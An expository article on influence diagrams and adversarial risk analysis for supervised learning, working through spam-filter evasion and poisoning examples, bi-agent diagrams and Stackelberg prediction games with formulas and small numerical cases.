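# Influence diagrams for adversarial supervised learning

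## Influence diagrams and supervised learning without an attacker

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem under uncertainty. Its nodes stand for uncertain quantities, choices and the value of outcomes. Its arrows show which quantities depend on which others and what the decision maker knows when choosing. Given the probabilities and utilities, a person or a computer can use the diagram to work out the best choice.

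In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new case, such as whether an email is spam or a payment is fraudulent. In applications like these, somebody gains from a wrong prediction and can alter data to cause one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro et al., 2020) describes fraudsters who learn that a huge transaction tends to raise an alarm and switch to several smaller ones. The learner, or the organisation that deploys it, is then a defender, and whoever alters the data is an attacker. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo et al., 2018) represents both in a single influence diagram, so that the defender can look for her best decision while allowing for what the attacker may do. Most elements of that diagram already appear in the diagram for a defender with no attacker.

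Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s as an alternative to decision trees, which draw every possible sequence of choices and events as a separate branch. As Shenoy (2009) points out in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, a problem with $n$ two-valued variables has $2^n$ such sequences, so a tree for fifty variables is impractical. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), the first application was a 1973 model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, built to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. It had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report, which readers had to track down until a journal printed it, as Horvitz (2005) explains in *From the Guest Editor*. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005)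 present the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and that people with little technical training can read.

### Nodes and arrows

A chance node (a circle or an oval) represents a quantity about which the decision maker is uncertain. A decision node (a square) represents a choice she fully controls. A utility node holds a function that scores each combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it); the machine learning papers draw it as a hexagon, other authors as a diamond or a rounded rectangle. A deterministic node, drawn with a double outline, represents a quantity that its parents fix completely. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a contest whose prize depends on two coin spins. A person may be unsure of the prize until she has seen both spins.

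The meaning of an arrow depends on the node it enters. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node expresses dependence. The chance node has a probability distribution conditional on its parents, and the utility function takes its parents as arguments. An arrow into a decision node is an information arc, which means that the decision maker knows the value at the tail when she makes the decision. It has no probabilities attached. Naveiro and colleagues draw information arcs as dashed lines to distinguish them from arrows that express dependence. Shachter warns against reading an information arc as showing what the decision "depends on", since every element of the diagram contributes to a good decision.

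The missing arrows in an influence diagram matter as much as the ones drawn. A missing arrow between two chance nodes means that, once certain other values are known, one quantity gives no further information about the other. Assuming this wrongly can be very expensive. Shachter recounts that for years the accepted model of contract bidding included the assumption that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from its rivals' bids. Oil companies lost many millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases before three analysts found the mistake in 1971.

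A missing information arc into a decision node means that the decision maker must choose without knowing the variable at the other end. Shachter's example is a holiday-maker who picks an activity after seeing a weather forecast. The weather has an arrow into the forecast, the forecast has an information arc into the choice, and her satisfaction depends on the weather and the activity. Without the information arc, she has to make one choice for all forecasts, which can never leave her better off. If an information arc is added from the weather to the choice, she is clairvoyant, because she knows the weather before she chooses. The difference in value between the diagrams with and without an arc is the value of the information that the arc supplies.

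It helps if arrows between chance nodes run from cause to effect, though they need not. An arrow between a fuel tank and its gauge can point either way and encode exactly the same probabilities. The direction matters when someone intervenes, because filling the tank moves the gauge, but pushing the needle adds no fuel. Similarly, a spammer who adds an innocuous word to a message makes it look more like legitimate mail, but it is still spam. This is a good reason to let the features depend on the label, as Naveiro and colleagues do.

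To be solvable, a diagram must contain no directed cycle, meaning no path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. If there are several decisions, they must be ordered in time, and the decision maker must remember her earlier choices and everything she had observed when she made them.

### Solving a diagram backwards

The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. Solving a diagram means finding, for every decision and every observation that may precede it, the choice with the highest expected utility. The calculation runs backwards in time. Suppose the decision maker observes $s$, chooses $d$, and never sees $z$ before choosing. The value of her problem is

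$$\sum_s p(s)\,\max_d \sum_z p(z\mid s)\,u(d,z).$$

The innermost operation averages over what she does not know, the next picks the best choice for each observation, and the outermost averages over the observations she might make. The order matters because moving the maximum inside the sum over $z$ would let her base her choice on a value she cannot see, which amounts to adding an information arc that the diagram does not have.

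Analysts at first had to convert a diagram into a decision tree to do this. Scott Olmsted proposed a direct method in a 1983 dissertation, and Ross Shachter gave it a firm mathematical basis in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). Shachter's algorithm solves any well-formed diagram by removing nodes until only a utility node is left. If a chance node's only arrow leads to the utility node, the algorithm removes it by averaging the utility over the node's possible values. It removes a decision node by maximising expected utility, once the decision maker knows every other quantity on which the utility still depends, and records the best choice for each observation before deleting the node. It can delete chance and decision nodes with no outgoing arrows without any calculation.

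The remaining obstacle is a chance node with an arrow into another chance node. The algorithm first reverses this arrow using Bayes' rule. It uses $p(a)$ and $p(b\mid a)$ to compute $p(b)=\sum_a p(a)\,p(b\mid a)$ and then $p(a\mid b)=p(a)\,p(b\mid a)/p(b)$. Each node inherits the other's parents, so a reversal can add arrows to the diagram.

Shenoy works a medical case through in full. A physician sees whether a patient has a symptom and then decides whether to treat. One patient in ten has the disease. The disease causes a pathological state in 80% of those who have it, and 15% of everyone else is in that state too. The symptom shows in 70% of patients who are in the state and in 20% of those who are not. The arrows therefore run from disease to state and from state to symptom, with an information arc from the symptom to the treatment decision. The utilities are these:

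| | Disease and state | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The physician observes neither the disease nor the state, so both nodes must be removed before the decision node. Reversing the arrow from disease to state gives the probability of the state, $0.08+0.135=0.215$, and the probability of the disease given the state, $0.08/0.215\approx 0.372$. Averaging over the disease leaves utilities that depend only on treatment and state. For example, the utility for a patient in the state is 7.49 with treatment and 1.26 without. Reversing the arrow from state to symptom gives a probability of 0.3075 for the symptom. Averaging over the state then gives treatment an expected utility of 5.76 when the symptom is present and 4.42 when it is absent, compared with 5.60 and 8.98 for no treatment. The best policy is therefore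 to treat exactly those patients who show the symptom, and averaging over the symptom gives this policy an expected utility of 7.99. A physician who never looked for the symptom would do best to treat nobody, for an expected utility of 7.94, so the information arc adds only about 0.05.

Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations for this solution and 59 for the decision tree. The solution needs fewer because it works with two or three variables at a time instead of first building the joint distribution of all the variables. It still does some unnecessary work, since arc reversal performs divisions that later multiplications undo. Influence diagrams are also poorly suited to problems where different choices lead to quite different sets of later events. Shachter says that many people still build their models as influence diagrams and solve them as decision trees.

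### The supervised-learning diagram

Rios Insua and colleagues divide supervised learning into an inference stage, which extracts information from the training data, and a decision stage, which uses it. The training data $\mathcal{T}$ are a set of instances with their labels. The chance node $\beta$ represents the unknown parameters of the model, such as the weights of a logistic regression. A new instance has features $x$ and a true label $y$, and the defender's only decision is which label $y_D$ to assign. Her utility $u_D(y,y_D)$ depends on both the true and assigned labels. Information arcs run into $y_D$ from $\mathcal{T}$ and $x$ but not from $y$, because the defender doesn't know the true label when she decides and has to use what she learns from the training data to predict it.

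In the inference stage the defender starts from a prior distribution $p(\beta)$ over the parameters and a likelihood $p(\mathcal{T}\mid\beta)$, the probability of the training data under each parameter value. Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior distribution:

$$p(\beta\mid\mathcal{T})\propto p(\beta)\,p(\mathcal{T}\mid\beta).$$

In the terms of the diagram this is an arc reversal. The model describes how parameters generate data, and the defender needs to reason from data to parameters. She never observes $\beta$, so she averages over it, and the result is the predictive distribution of the label:

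$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{T})=\int p(y\mid x,\beta)\,p(\beta\mid\mathcal{T})\,d\beta.$$

In the decision stage she averages once more, over the label she cannot see, and picks the best decision for the $x$ in front of her:

$$\psi(y_D\mid x,\mathcal{T})=\int u_D(y,y_D)\,p(y\mid x,\mathcal{T})\,dy,\qquad y_D^*=\arg\max_{y_D}\psi(y_D\mid x,\mathcal{T}).$$

If the set of labels is finite, the last integral is a sum. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) uses a rule of the same form, and explains that the utility depends on the outcome $y$ rather than the parameters because in many applications the decision affects the outcome.

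The choice of utility function can change the chosen label even when the probabilities stay fixed. A 0-1 utility gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so the rule picks the most probable label. Other functions weigh the two kinds of error differently. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should react cautiously whenever it is unsure what an object is, even though this causes false alarms and unnecessary reactions.

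Modellers often do not carry out the full calculation. For a large neural network, averaging over $\beta$ may take too much computation, and the same paper notes that modellers then approximate the single most probable parameter value and predict from that alone. Some methods, such as support vector machines, map features straight to labels without producing probabilities, so their outputs need a further calibration step before the rule can apply.

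The rule takes two inputs from the outside world, $x$ and $\mathcal{T}$, and an attacker can tamper with either. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) gives the standard division into evasion and poisoning attacks. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time, so the defender sees $x'$ instead of $x$. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so she learns from $\mathcal{T}'$ instead of $\mathcal{T}$.

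### A spam filter with one feature

A small spam filter illustrates the whole calculation. Suppose 40% of incoming mail is spam, so $p(y=\text{spam})=0.4$. This is close to the 39.4% in the collection of 4,601 emails that *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* uses for its experiments. The paper records the presence or absence of 54 words in each message, but this example uses only one, a "good word", meaning a word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The word is present ($x=1$) in 10% of spam and 60% of legitimate messages.

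Those two word rates can come from just sixteen training messages. Suppose the defender takes the 40% as given and starts from a uniform prior on each rate. Her training data contain eight spam messages, none with the word, and eight legitimate ones, five with it. Her predictive probability that the next message contains the word is then $(0+1)/(8+2)=0.1$ if it is spam and $(5+1)/(8+2)=0.6$ if it is legitimate. If she had used the raw frequency of zero in eight for spam, she would have treated the word as proof that a message is legitimate, based on only eight examples. Because this model describes how labels generate features, she first averages over the parameters to get these probabilities, then applies Bayes' rule to them.

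Multiplying the class probabilities by the word rates gives the joint distribution:

| | Word present | Word absent |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Legitimate | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A message with the word is spam with probability $0.04/0.40=0.1$, and a message without it with probability $0.36/0.60=0.6$. Under 0-1 utility, the filter therefore lets through mail that contains the word and flags mail that does not. It correctly classifies legitimate messages with the word and spam without it, which make up a fraction $0.36+0.36=0.72$ of all messages. A defender who could not see whether the word was present would let everything through and be right 60% of the time, so the information arc from $x$ raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. Knowing the true label would raise it by another 28 points, to 100%.

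The filter that gets 72% catches 90% of spam but also flags 40% of legitimate mail, which few users would accept. Suppose that flagging a legitimate message has utility $-k$ instead of 0. For a message without the word, flagging then has expected utility $0.6-0.4k$ and letting it through has expected utility 0.4, so the defender should flag it only if $k$ is below 0.5. If $k$ is above 0.5, she lets everything through, and observing the word has no value to her because she would make the same choice whether or not it was there.

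## How the attacker enters the diagram

The one-word spam filter is right 72% of the time only if spammers don't change their messages. If they add the good word to every spam message that lacks it, the filter lets all the spam through and still flags the 40% of legitimate mail without the word, so its accuracy falls to 36%. Real filters have the same weakness. Rios Insua and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds one good word to spam, and the share of spam that a standard classifier missed rose from 19% to about 50%. The share of legitimate mail it flagged stayed the same, because this attacker had no reason to change legitimate messages.

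To plan for such an attacker, the defender needs a diagram that includes both his decisions and hers. The backward calculation for a single decision maker does not carry over directly, because it removes each decision node by maximising one utility function and assumes the decision maker remembers everything she saw earlier. With two agents, each decision node has to be solved with its owner's utility and probabilities, and the defender may never learn what the attacker saw.

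In 1986 Shachter named diagrams with several decision makers as a major open problem, according to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025). In 2003 Koller and Milch gave an algorithm that finds Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The algorithm requires common knowledge, meaning that both agents know the relevant utilities and probabilities, know that the other knows them, and so on. *Adversarial risk analysis for bi-agent influence diagrams* (Gonzalez Ortega, Rios Insua and Cano, 2019) dropped that requirement and advised only one of the two agents. Its approach, adversarial risk analysis, maximises that agent's expected utility and treats the opponent's decision as a random quantity to forecast.

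### The two-agent diagram

A bi-agent influence diagram (BAID) includes the decisions and utilities of both the defender and the attacker. White nodes concern only the defender, grey nodes only the attacker, and striped nodes both. Rios Insua and colleagues drew the general version for supervised learning in a 2020 preprint, and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the work in 2023. The published title has "Bayesian Perspectives" in place of "Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis". The table lists the nodes and the arrows that the preprint's formulas imply.

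| Node | Kind | Meaning | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | chance | model parameters | none |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | chance | original training data | $\beta$ |
| $x$ | chance | original features of a new instance | none |
| $y$ | chance | its true label | $x$, $\beta$ |
| $a_T$ | attacker's decision | poisoning attack | $\mathcal{T}$, $x$, $y$ |
| $a_O$ | attacker's decision | evasion attack | $\mathcal{T}$, $x$, $y$ |
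| $\mathcal{T}'$ | deterministic | training data the defender receives | $\mathcal{T}$, $a_T$ |
| $x'$ | deterministic | features the defender receives | $x$, $a_O$ |
| $y_D$ | defender's decision | label she assigns | $\mathcal{T}'$, $x'$ |
| $u_D$ | utility | defender's utility | $y$, $y_D$ |
| $u_A$ | utility | attacker's utility | $y$, $y_D$, $a_T$, $a_O$ |

With the attacker in the diagram, the defender's information arcs start at $\mathcal{T}'$ and $x'$ instead of $\mathcal{T}$ and $x$, so she sees neither the original data nor the attacks. The attacker's information arcs start at the original data and the true label, since a spammer knows that his message is spam. He has no arc from $y_D$, so he must predict how the defender will react.

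The nodes $\mathcal{T}'$ and $x'$ are deterministic because Rios Insua and colleagues assume that an attack always turns the same input into the same output, so $x'=a_O(x)$ and $\mathcal{T}'=a_T(\mathcal{T})$. There is no arrow from $x'$ to $y$ because altering a message does not change its true label. The attacks have arrows into $u_A$ because they may require money or effort from the attacker, but they have none into $u_D$ because an attack harms the defender only by leading her to assign a worse label.

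The attacker observes the original training data and the new instance, then chooses his attacks, which determine $\mathcal{T}'$ and $x'$. The defender learns from $\mathcal{T}'$, observes $x'$ and assigns a label, and both agents then receive their utilities. The preprint lets the attacker choose $a_T$ and $a_O$ together after seeing the new instance, which fits an attacker who corrupts a filter to get one particular message through. But an attacker often has to poison the training data long before he knows which message he will send. In that case, the node $a_T$ loses its arcs from $x$ and $y$, and he has to average over the messages he might send later.

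The simpler cases arise when an attack is the identity, meaning that it changes nothing. If $a_T$ is the identity, then $\mathcal{T}'=\mathcal{T}$, so the defender learns as she would without an attacker, and only evasion remains. If $a_O$ is the identity, then $x'=x$ and only poisoning remains. If both are the identity, the diagram reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

A defender who does not know about the attacker treats $\mathcal{T}'$ and $x'$ as the originals. She computes the posterior $p(\beta\mid\mathcal{T}')$ and picks the label that maximises her usual expected utility, $\psi_D(y_D\mid x',\mathcal{T}')$. Her calculation is correct for the diagram without an attacker, but that diagram no longer describes her situation. How much this reduces her accuracy depends on the model. In the spam experiments reported in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine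 Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), a random forest was the most accurate of four classifiers on clean data, at 94.6%, and the least accurate on attacked data, at 66.3%.

### One diagram for each agent

The defender does not know the attacker's utilities or beliefs, so she cannot solve his decision nodes directly, but she can split the joint diagram into two ordinary influence diagrams.

In her own diagram, $a_T$ and $a_O$ become chance nodes and $u_A$ disappears. The arrows into the two attack nodes stay, but they now express dependence. Because arrows run from $x$ and $y$ into $a_O$, she needs a distribution $p(a_O\mid x,y)$, which is her forecast of what the attacker does with each kind of message.

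In the attacker's diagram, $y_D$ becomes a chance node and $u_D$ disappears. Because arrows run from $\mathcal{T}'$ and $x'$ into $y_D$, the attacker now needs $p_A(y_D\mid x',\mathcal{T}')$, his probability that the defender will assign a given label to the data he lets her see. He already knows $y$, so the parameters $\beta$ matter to him only because they affect her decision.

For evasion alone, Naveiro and colleagues list what the defender needs to solve her diagram: the probability of each label, the distribution of features for each label, the effect of each attack on each input, her own utility, and the probability of each attack given the features and label, $p(a_O\mid x,y)$. She can estimate the label and feature distributions from clean training data, and the effect of a deterministic attack is known. Only $p(a_O\mid x,y)$ requires her to reason about the attacker, so she draws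 the attacker's diagram to obtain it.

Adversarial risk analysis treats a problem from one agent's side, here the defender's, using only her beliefs and knowledge (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*). The attacker's diagram is therefore the defender's model of him. He may have different options or aims than she supposes, and any such mistake carries over into her forecast.

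### From a threat to a defence

Rios Insua and colleagues organise the work in three steps, which they adapt from standard practice in machine learning security:

1. Model the threat. The defender draws the attacker's decision problem as she sees it.
2. Simulate attacks. She expresses her uncertainty about his utilities and probabilities as distributions, draws from them repeatedly, and finds his best attack for each draw. The frequencies of these attacks give her forecast.
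3. Choose the defence. She joins his diagram to hers, averages over his possible attacks and maximises her own expected utility.

In *Adversarial ML*, Naveiro calls the same steps gathering intelligence, forecasting likely attacks and protecting the algorithm. In standard practice, the simulation step finds the most effective attack within some limit, such as a budget. Adversarial risk analysis replaces this single attack with a distribution over attacks.

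To model the threat, the defender assesses the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and represents them in the diagram. The attacker's goals determine his utility $u_A$. In an integrity violation, he wants particular malicious instances to pass as legitimate. Naveiro and colleagues give such an attacker zero utility for legitimate messages, whatever the filter does with them, so he leaves them alone because altering them would take effort and gain him nothing. In an availability violation, he wants to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. His utility is then high whenever $y_D\neq y$, so legitimate messages become worth altering too. Some attackers instead want to extract information about the system. The general diagram has no node for what such an attacker learns, so the defender would have to add one.

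The attacker's knowledge determines his information arcs, and whatever he does not know becomes a chance node in his diagram. A white-box attacker knows everything about the learning system and can work out which label each altered input will receive, so every $p_A(y_D\mid x',\mathcal{T}')$ is 0 or 1. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this almost never realistic, except perhaps for insiders. A black-box attacker can query the system but does not know its data, features or algorithm, so he has no arc from $\mathcal{T}$. The general diagram, in which he sees the training data but has to guess the defender's decision, represents a gray-box attacker, who knows part of the system. Deciding which arcs to draw requires a security review of what outsiders can reach. Whether the attacker sees the defender's choice of algorithm before he acts also affects how the problem is solved.

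The attacker's capabilities determine which nodes in the defender's part of the diagram his decisions affect. Poisoning affects $\mathcal{T}'$, and evasion affects $x'$. Rios Insua and colleagues also describe structural attackers, who change the process that generates the data, and parallel attackers, whose other decisions affect the defender's losses directly. One spammer could combine these attacks by sending so much spam that its share of all mail rises, altering the wording of some messages, and making business decisions that hurt the defender. The diagram would need an arrow into the distribution of $y$ to represent the increase in spam and an arrow into $u_D$ to represent the business decisions.

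### The attacker's objective

The attacker chooses the pair of attacks with the highest expected utility:

$$(a_T^*,a_O^*)=\arg\max_{(a_T,a_O)}\;\sum_{y_D}p_A(y_D\mid x',\mathcal{T}')\;u_A(y_D,y,a_T,a_O),\qquad x'=a_O(x),\quad \mathcal{T}'=a_T(\mathcal{T}).$$

The sum runs over the labels the defender might assign, as it does in Naveiro and colleagues' two-label case. The preprint has an integral over $y$ instead. That must be a slip, because the attacker knows the true label and is uncertain about the label the defender will assign.

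Suppose a spammer gets utility 1 if a spam message gets through and 0 otherwise, and adding the good word reduces his utility by 0.05. He believes the filter passes 90% of messages with the word and 20% of those without it. For a message that lacks the word, adding it has expected utility $0.9-0.05=0.85$, compared with 0.2 for leaving the message alone, so he adds it.

He could also poison the training data, and his best evasion attack depends on whether he has already done so. If he gets the word into four of the filter's eight spam training messages, none of which had it before, the defender's estimate of how often spam contains it rises from 0.1 to $(4+1)/(8+2)=0.5$. For a message with the word, the joint probabilities in her calculation are then $0.4\times0.5=0.20$ for spam and 0.36 for legitimate mail. Without the word they are 0.20 and 0.24, so the filter now lets everything through.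 If the spammer knows this, he leaves his next message alone, because adding the word would gain him nothing and lower his utility by 0.05.

The defender does not know the attacker's utility function or probabilities, so she models them as random, writing $U_A$ and $P_A$. His best pair of attacks is then random too. Her forecast, $p(a_T,a_O\mid\mathcal{T},x,y)$, is the probability that this best pair is $(a_T,a_O)$.

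### The defender's objective and its assumptions

If the defender knew which attacks the attacker had used and could undo them, she would recover the original data and apply her usual rule. Since she does not know, Rios Insua and colleagues have her average over the possibilities and choose the label $y_D$ that maximises

$$\int\left[\int\psi_D\big(y_D\mid a_O^{-1}(x'),a_T^{-1}(\mathcal{T}')\big)\,p(a_T\mid\mathcal{T}')\,da_T\right]p(a_O\mid x')\,da_O.$$

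For each pair of attacks, she reverses the alterations, computes the label's expected utility as if there were no attacker, and weights the result by the probability of those attacks given what she received. If she is certain that both attacks are the identity, this reduces to the ordinary rule for supervised learning.

Her forecast runs from original data to attacks, whereas the weights in this objective run from altered data to attacks. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. For evasion,

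$$p(a_O\mid x')\propto\sum_{x:\,a_O(x)=x'}\;\sum_y p(x,y)\,p(a_O\mid x,y).$$

Rios Insua and colleagues leave this conversion to be worked out for each application. Their objective also relies on assumptions that often fail.

**Undoing an attack.** The notation $a_O^{-1}(x')$ makes sense only if each altered input has exactly one original. If a spammer's attack is to make sure the good word is in the message, then messages with and without the word both end up with $x'=1$, and even a defender who knows the attack cannot tell which message the spammer started from. Poisoning has the same problem. If the spammer makes sure the word is in four particular training messages, any of the four may already have contained it, so there are $2^4=16$ possible original data sets.

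The number of possible originals grows quickly with the number of features. If an attacker can add any of the words a filter looks for, a message containing twenty of them has $2^{20}$ possible originals, about a million. Gallego Alcalá writes $a^{-1}(x')$ only for convenience, warns that the set of originals is typically very large, and suggests approximating it by all inputs within some distance of $x'$. Naveiro averages over a distribution $p(x\mid x')$ of originals instead of using an inverse.

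Even when the defender can undo every attack, the objective can lead to poor decisions, because $\psi_D$ predicts the label from the original features alone and ignores the attack. The attack is evidence about the label, since in the two-agent diagram the attacker sees the true label before he acts.

Suppose again that spammers add the word to every spam message that lacks it and leave all other messages unchanged. A message then arrives with the word and is spam with probability $0.04+0.36=0.40$, and arrives with the word and is legitimate with probability 0.36. Of the messages that arrive with the word, a fraction $0.36/0.76\approx0.47$ were altered. The objective uses the probability of spam among messages that originally lacked the word, 0.6, for an altered message and 0.1 for an unaltered one. The average is about 0.34, so the defender lets messages with the word through. A message without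 the word must be unaltered, and the objective assigns it a spam probability of 0.6, so she flags it. A defender unaware of the attacker would make the same decisions, which are right 36% of the time.

But only spam is altered here. A message with the word is spam with probability $0.40/0.76\approx0.53$, and a message without it is always legitimate. The defender should flag the first and pass the second, which makes her right 64% of the time. Naveiro and colleagues avoid the error in their treatment of evasion by using a separate forecast for each label. The averaging is correct if the attack does not depend on the label once the original features are known. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) builds this condition into its model by describing the alteration with a conditional distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, which depends on the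 original features $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ of the label model, but not on the label $y$. Because the alteration is random, the model does not need an invertible attack either.

The objective averages over the two attacks separately, multiplying $p(a_T\mid\mathcal{T}')$ by $p(a_O\mid x')$ as though the attacks were independent given the data the defender received. But the attacker chooses them together, and the spammer who had poisoned the filter no longer needed to alter his message. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker used exactly one of the two attacks, and considers each equally likely. Averaging separately assigns probability one quarter to his having used both and one quarter to his having used neither, so half of the weight falls on cases she knows are impossible.

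The separation also assumes that the new input does not affect what she learned in training. Arce and colleagues show that this is an approximation even when the training data are clean. If the attacker tailors his alteration to the model's parameters, $x'$ carries some information about them. Their simpler defence ignores this information, on the grounds that one test input adds very little to a whole training set. It gives equal weight to every parameter value sampled from the posterior. An alternative gives more weight to the values that better explain the observed input.

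The defender can avoid all of these assumptions by working forwards through the diagram. She maximises $\sum_y u_D(y,y_D)\,p(y\mid x',\mathcal{T}')$, where

$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{T}')\propto\sum_{\substack{\mathcal{T},\,a_T:\\ a_T(\mathcal{T})=\mathcal{T}'}}\;\sum_{\substack{x,\,a_O:\\ a_O(x)=x'}}p(\mathcal{T},x,y)\,p(a_T,a_O\mid\mathcal{T},x,y).$$

Each possible original contributes its own term, so the defender doesn't have to invert anything. The forecast depends on the label and covers both attacks jointly. The sum is difficult to compute because it has so many terms. The collection of 4,601 emails, with 54 words recorded for each, has $2^{248{,}454}$ possible sets of features before counting any attacks. If the defender can trust her training data, the sum over $\mathcal{T}$ disappears, and she only has to consider the possible originals of the message she is classifying.

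## Who sees what before deciding, and how each version is solved

A defender who works forwards through the two-agent diagram must forecast the attack, and a spammer's best attack depends on whether he has seen her filter. If he has, he can check whether adding a word gets his message through. Otherwise, he must guess how she will treat the message while she guesses what he has done to it. Rios Insua and colleagues set out three versions of the problem, which differ mainly in their information arcs.

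In each version, the defender chooses a classification rule $d$ and the attacker chooses an attack $a$. The rule determines the label $y_D$ for every input $x'$, so $y_D$ becomes a deterministic node. The two choices lead to an outcome $s$, such as a message getting through. Averaging each agent's utility over $s$ gives the expected utilities $\psi_D(d,a)$ and $\psi_A(d,a)$. In the third version, the defender also has information $v$ that the attacker lacks.

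| Version | Information arcs | Type of attack | Equilibrium solution | Forecast the defender needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | $d\to a$ | white-box | his best response to each $d$, then her best $d$ | $p_D(a\mid d)$ |
| Simultaneous | none between $d$ and $a$ | black-box | Nash or Bayes-Nash equilibrium | $\pi_D(a)$ |
| Private information | $v\to d$ and $d\to a$, but not $v\to a$ | gray-box | equilibrium of a signalling game | $p_D(a\mid d)$ |

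### The attacker sees the model

If the attacker sees the rule before he acts, the defender is the leader and he is the follower in what economists call a Stackelberg game. The solution runs backwards. It finds his best response to every rule she might choose, and then her best rule given those responses:

$$a^*(d)=\arg\max_a\psi_A(d,a),\qquad d^*=\arg\max_d\psi_D\big(d,a^*(d)\big).$$

The result is a Nash equilibrium. It is also subgame-perfect, which means that the attacker would be responding in his own best interest to any rule, including those she did not choose. He needs no knowledge of her utilities, because he can see what she did. She does need to know his utilities and probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis drops that requirement and replaces the single response $a^*(d)$ with a forecast:

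$$d^*=\arg\max_d\int\psi_D(d,a)\,p_D(a\mid d)\,da.$$

Suppose the defender announces the one-word spam filter before any mail arrives. If she announces that she will pass everything, spammers have no reason to add the good word, and she is right about the 60% of mail that is legitimate. If she announces that she will flag mail without the word, a spammer whose message lacks it will add it if doing so costs him less than he gains from getting the message through. Let $q$ be the probability that his cost is low enough. Spam that originally lacks the word makes up 36% of mail, and the filter catches it with probability $1-q$. The filter's accuracy is therefore $0.72-0.36q$, which is better than the 0.60 she gets by passing everything only if $q$ is below 1/3.

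John Harsanyi's 1967 theory of games with incomplete information is another way to handle the unknown cost. The attacker has a type $\tau$, known only to him, which fixes his utilities and probabilities, and the defender has a prior $\pi(\tau)$ over types. She chooses $d$ to maximise $\int\psi_D(d,a^*(d,\tau))\,\pi(\tau)\,d\tau$. Banks and colleagues show that in the sequential game this gives the same answer as adversarial risk analysis. She can compute her forecast from the prior, because $p_D(a\mid d)$ is the total probability of the types whose best response to $d$ is $a$. In the spam example, $q$ is the total probability of the types with low costs.

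The defender may do better still by announcing a filter that flags only a fraction $f$ of mail without the word, chosen at random. If getting a message through is worth 1 to the spammer, adding the word gains him $f$ on average, so he adds it only if his cost of doing so is less than $f$. Suppose she thinks this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. He then adds the word with probability $f/2$, and her accuracy is $0.60+0.12f-0.18f^2$. Passing everything gives 0.60, flagging every message without the word gives 0.54, and flagging a third of them gives 0.62.

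If she knows that his cost is exactly 0.05, flagging with probability just under 0.05 is enough to make him leave his messages alone. If she flags with probability exactly 0.05, he is indifferent between leaving them alone, which gives her an accuracy of 0.606, and altering them, which gives her 0.588, so she has to decide which she expects him to do.

### Stackelberg games for training models

Brückner and Scheffer applied this order of moves to model training in 2011, in what they called Stackelberg prediction games. The defender chooses the parameters $d$ of a predictive model, and the attacker, who has seen them, transforms the data $\mathcal{T}$ into $a(\mathcal{T})$. Each agent minimises a cost estimated from the data:

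$$\min_d\ \hat c_D\big(d,a^*(\mathcal{T})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^*(\mathcal{T})\in\arg\min_{a(\mathcal{T})}\hat c_A\big(d,a(\mathcal{T})\big).$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem contains another. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) notes that it is NP-hard in general, even for a linear model with squared errors, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Brückner and Scheffer kept to simple classes of games they could solve analytically.

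They also made assumptions that give the attacker a single best response, which rules out ties. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) dropped those assumptions and reported significantly better performance. "Pessimistic" means that if several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the learner prepares for the one worst for her. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) belongs to the same line of work.

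Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, extended the pessimistic approach to models that predict a number. Their example is a seller whose house is 4 km from a station and who understates the distance to get a higher valuation. With no limit on his lies, a simulated seller would put the house next door to the station, and a real surveyor would notice. The model therefore requires the altered features to stay similar to the true ones. If $S(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best permitted alterations when the model has weights $w$, the learner solves

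$$\min_w\ \max_{X\in S(w)}F(w,X),$$

where $F$ adds her average squared error on unaltered data to her average squared error on the altered data $X$.

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, with 10% of each test set altered to push the prediction up by two standard deviations. It had a lower error than ordinary regression and a version of Brückner and Scheffer's method, but only with suitable settings. The best results came from letting the simulated attacker alter one training example for wine and two for houses. As the attacker gained control of more examples, the error rose to about that of ordinary regression. They conclude that overestimating the attacker's power makes predictions worse.

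The experiment supports that conclusion better than it supports the game behind the method. The formula for the test attacks uses an initial set of weights, not those of the finished model, so the simulated attackers had not seen the model they were trying to fool. The similarity measure compares only the proportions between features, so doubling every feature counts as no change. The pessimistic treatment of ties should also make no difference here, because attacks that are equally good for the seller lead to the same prediction, and the learner's error depends only on that prediction.

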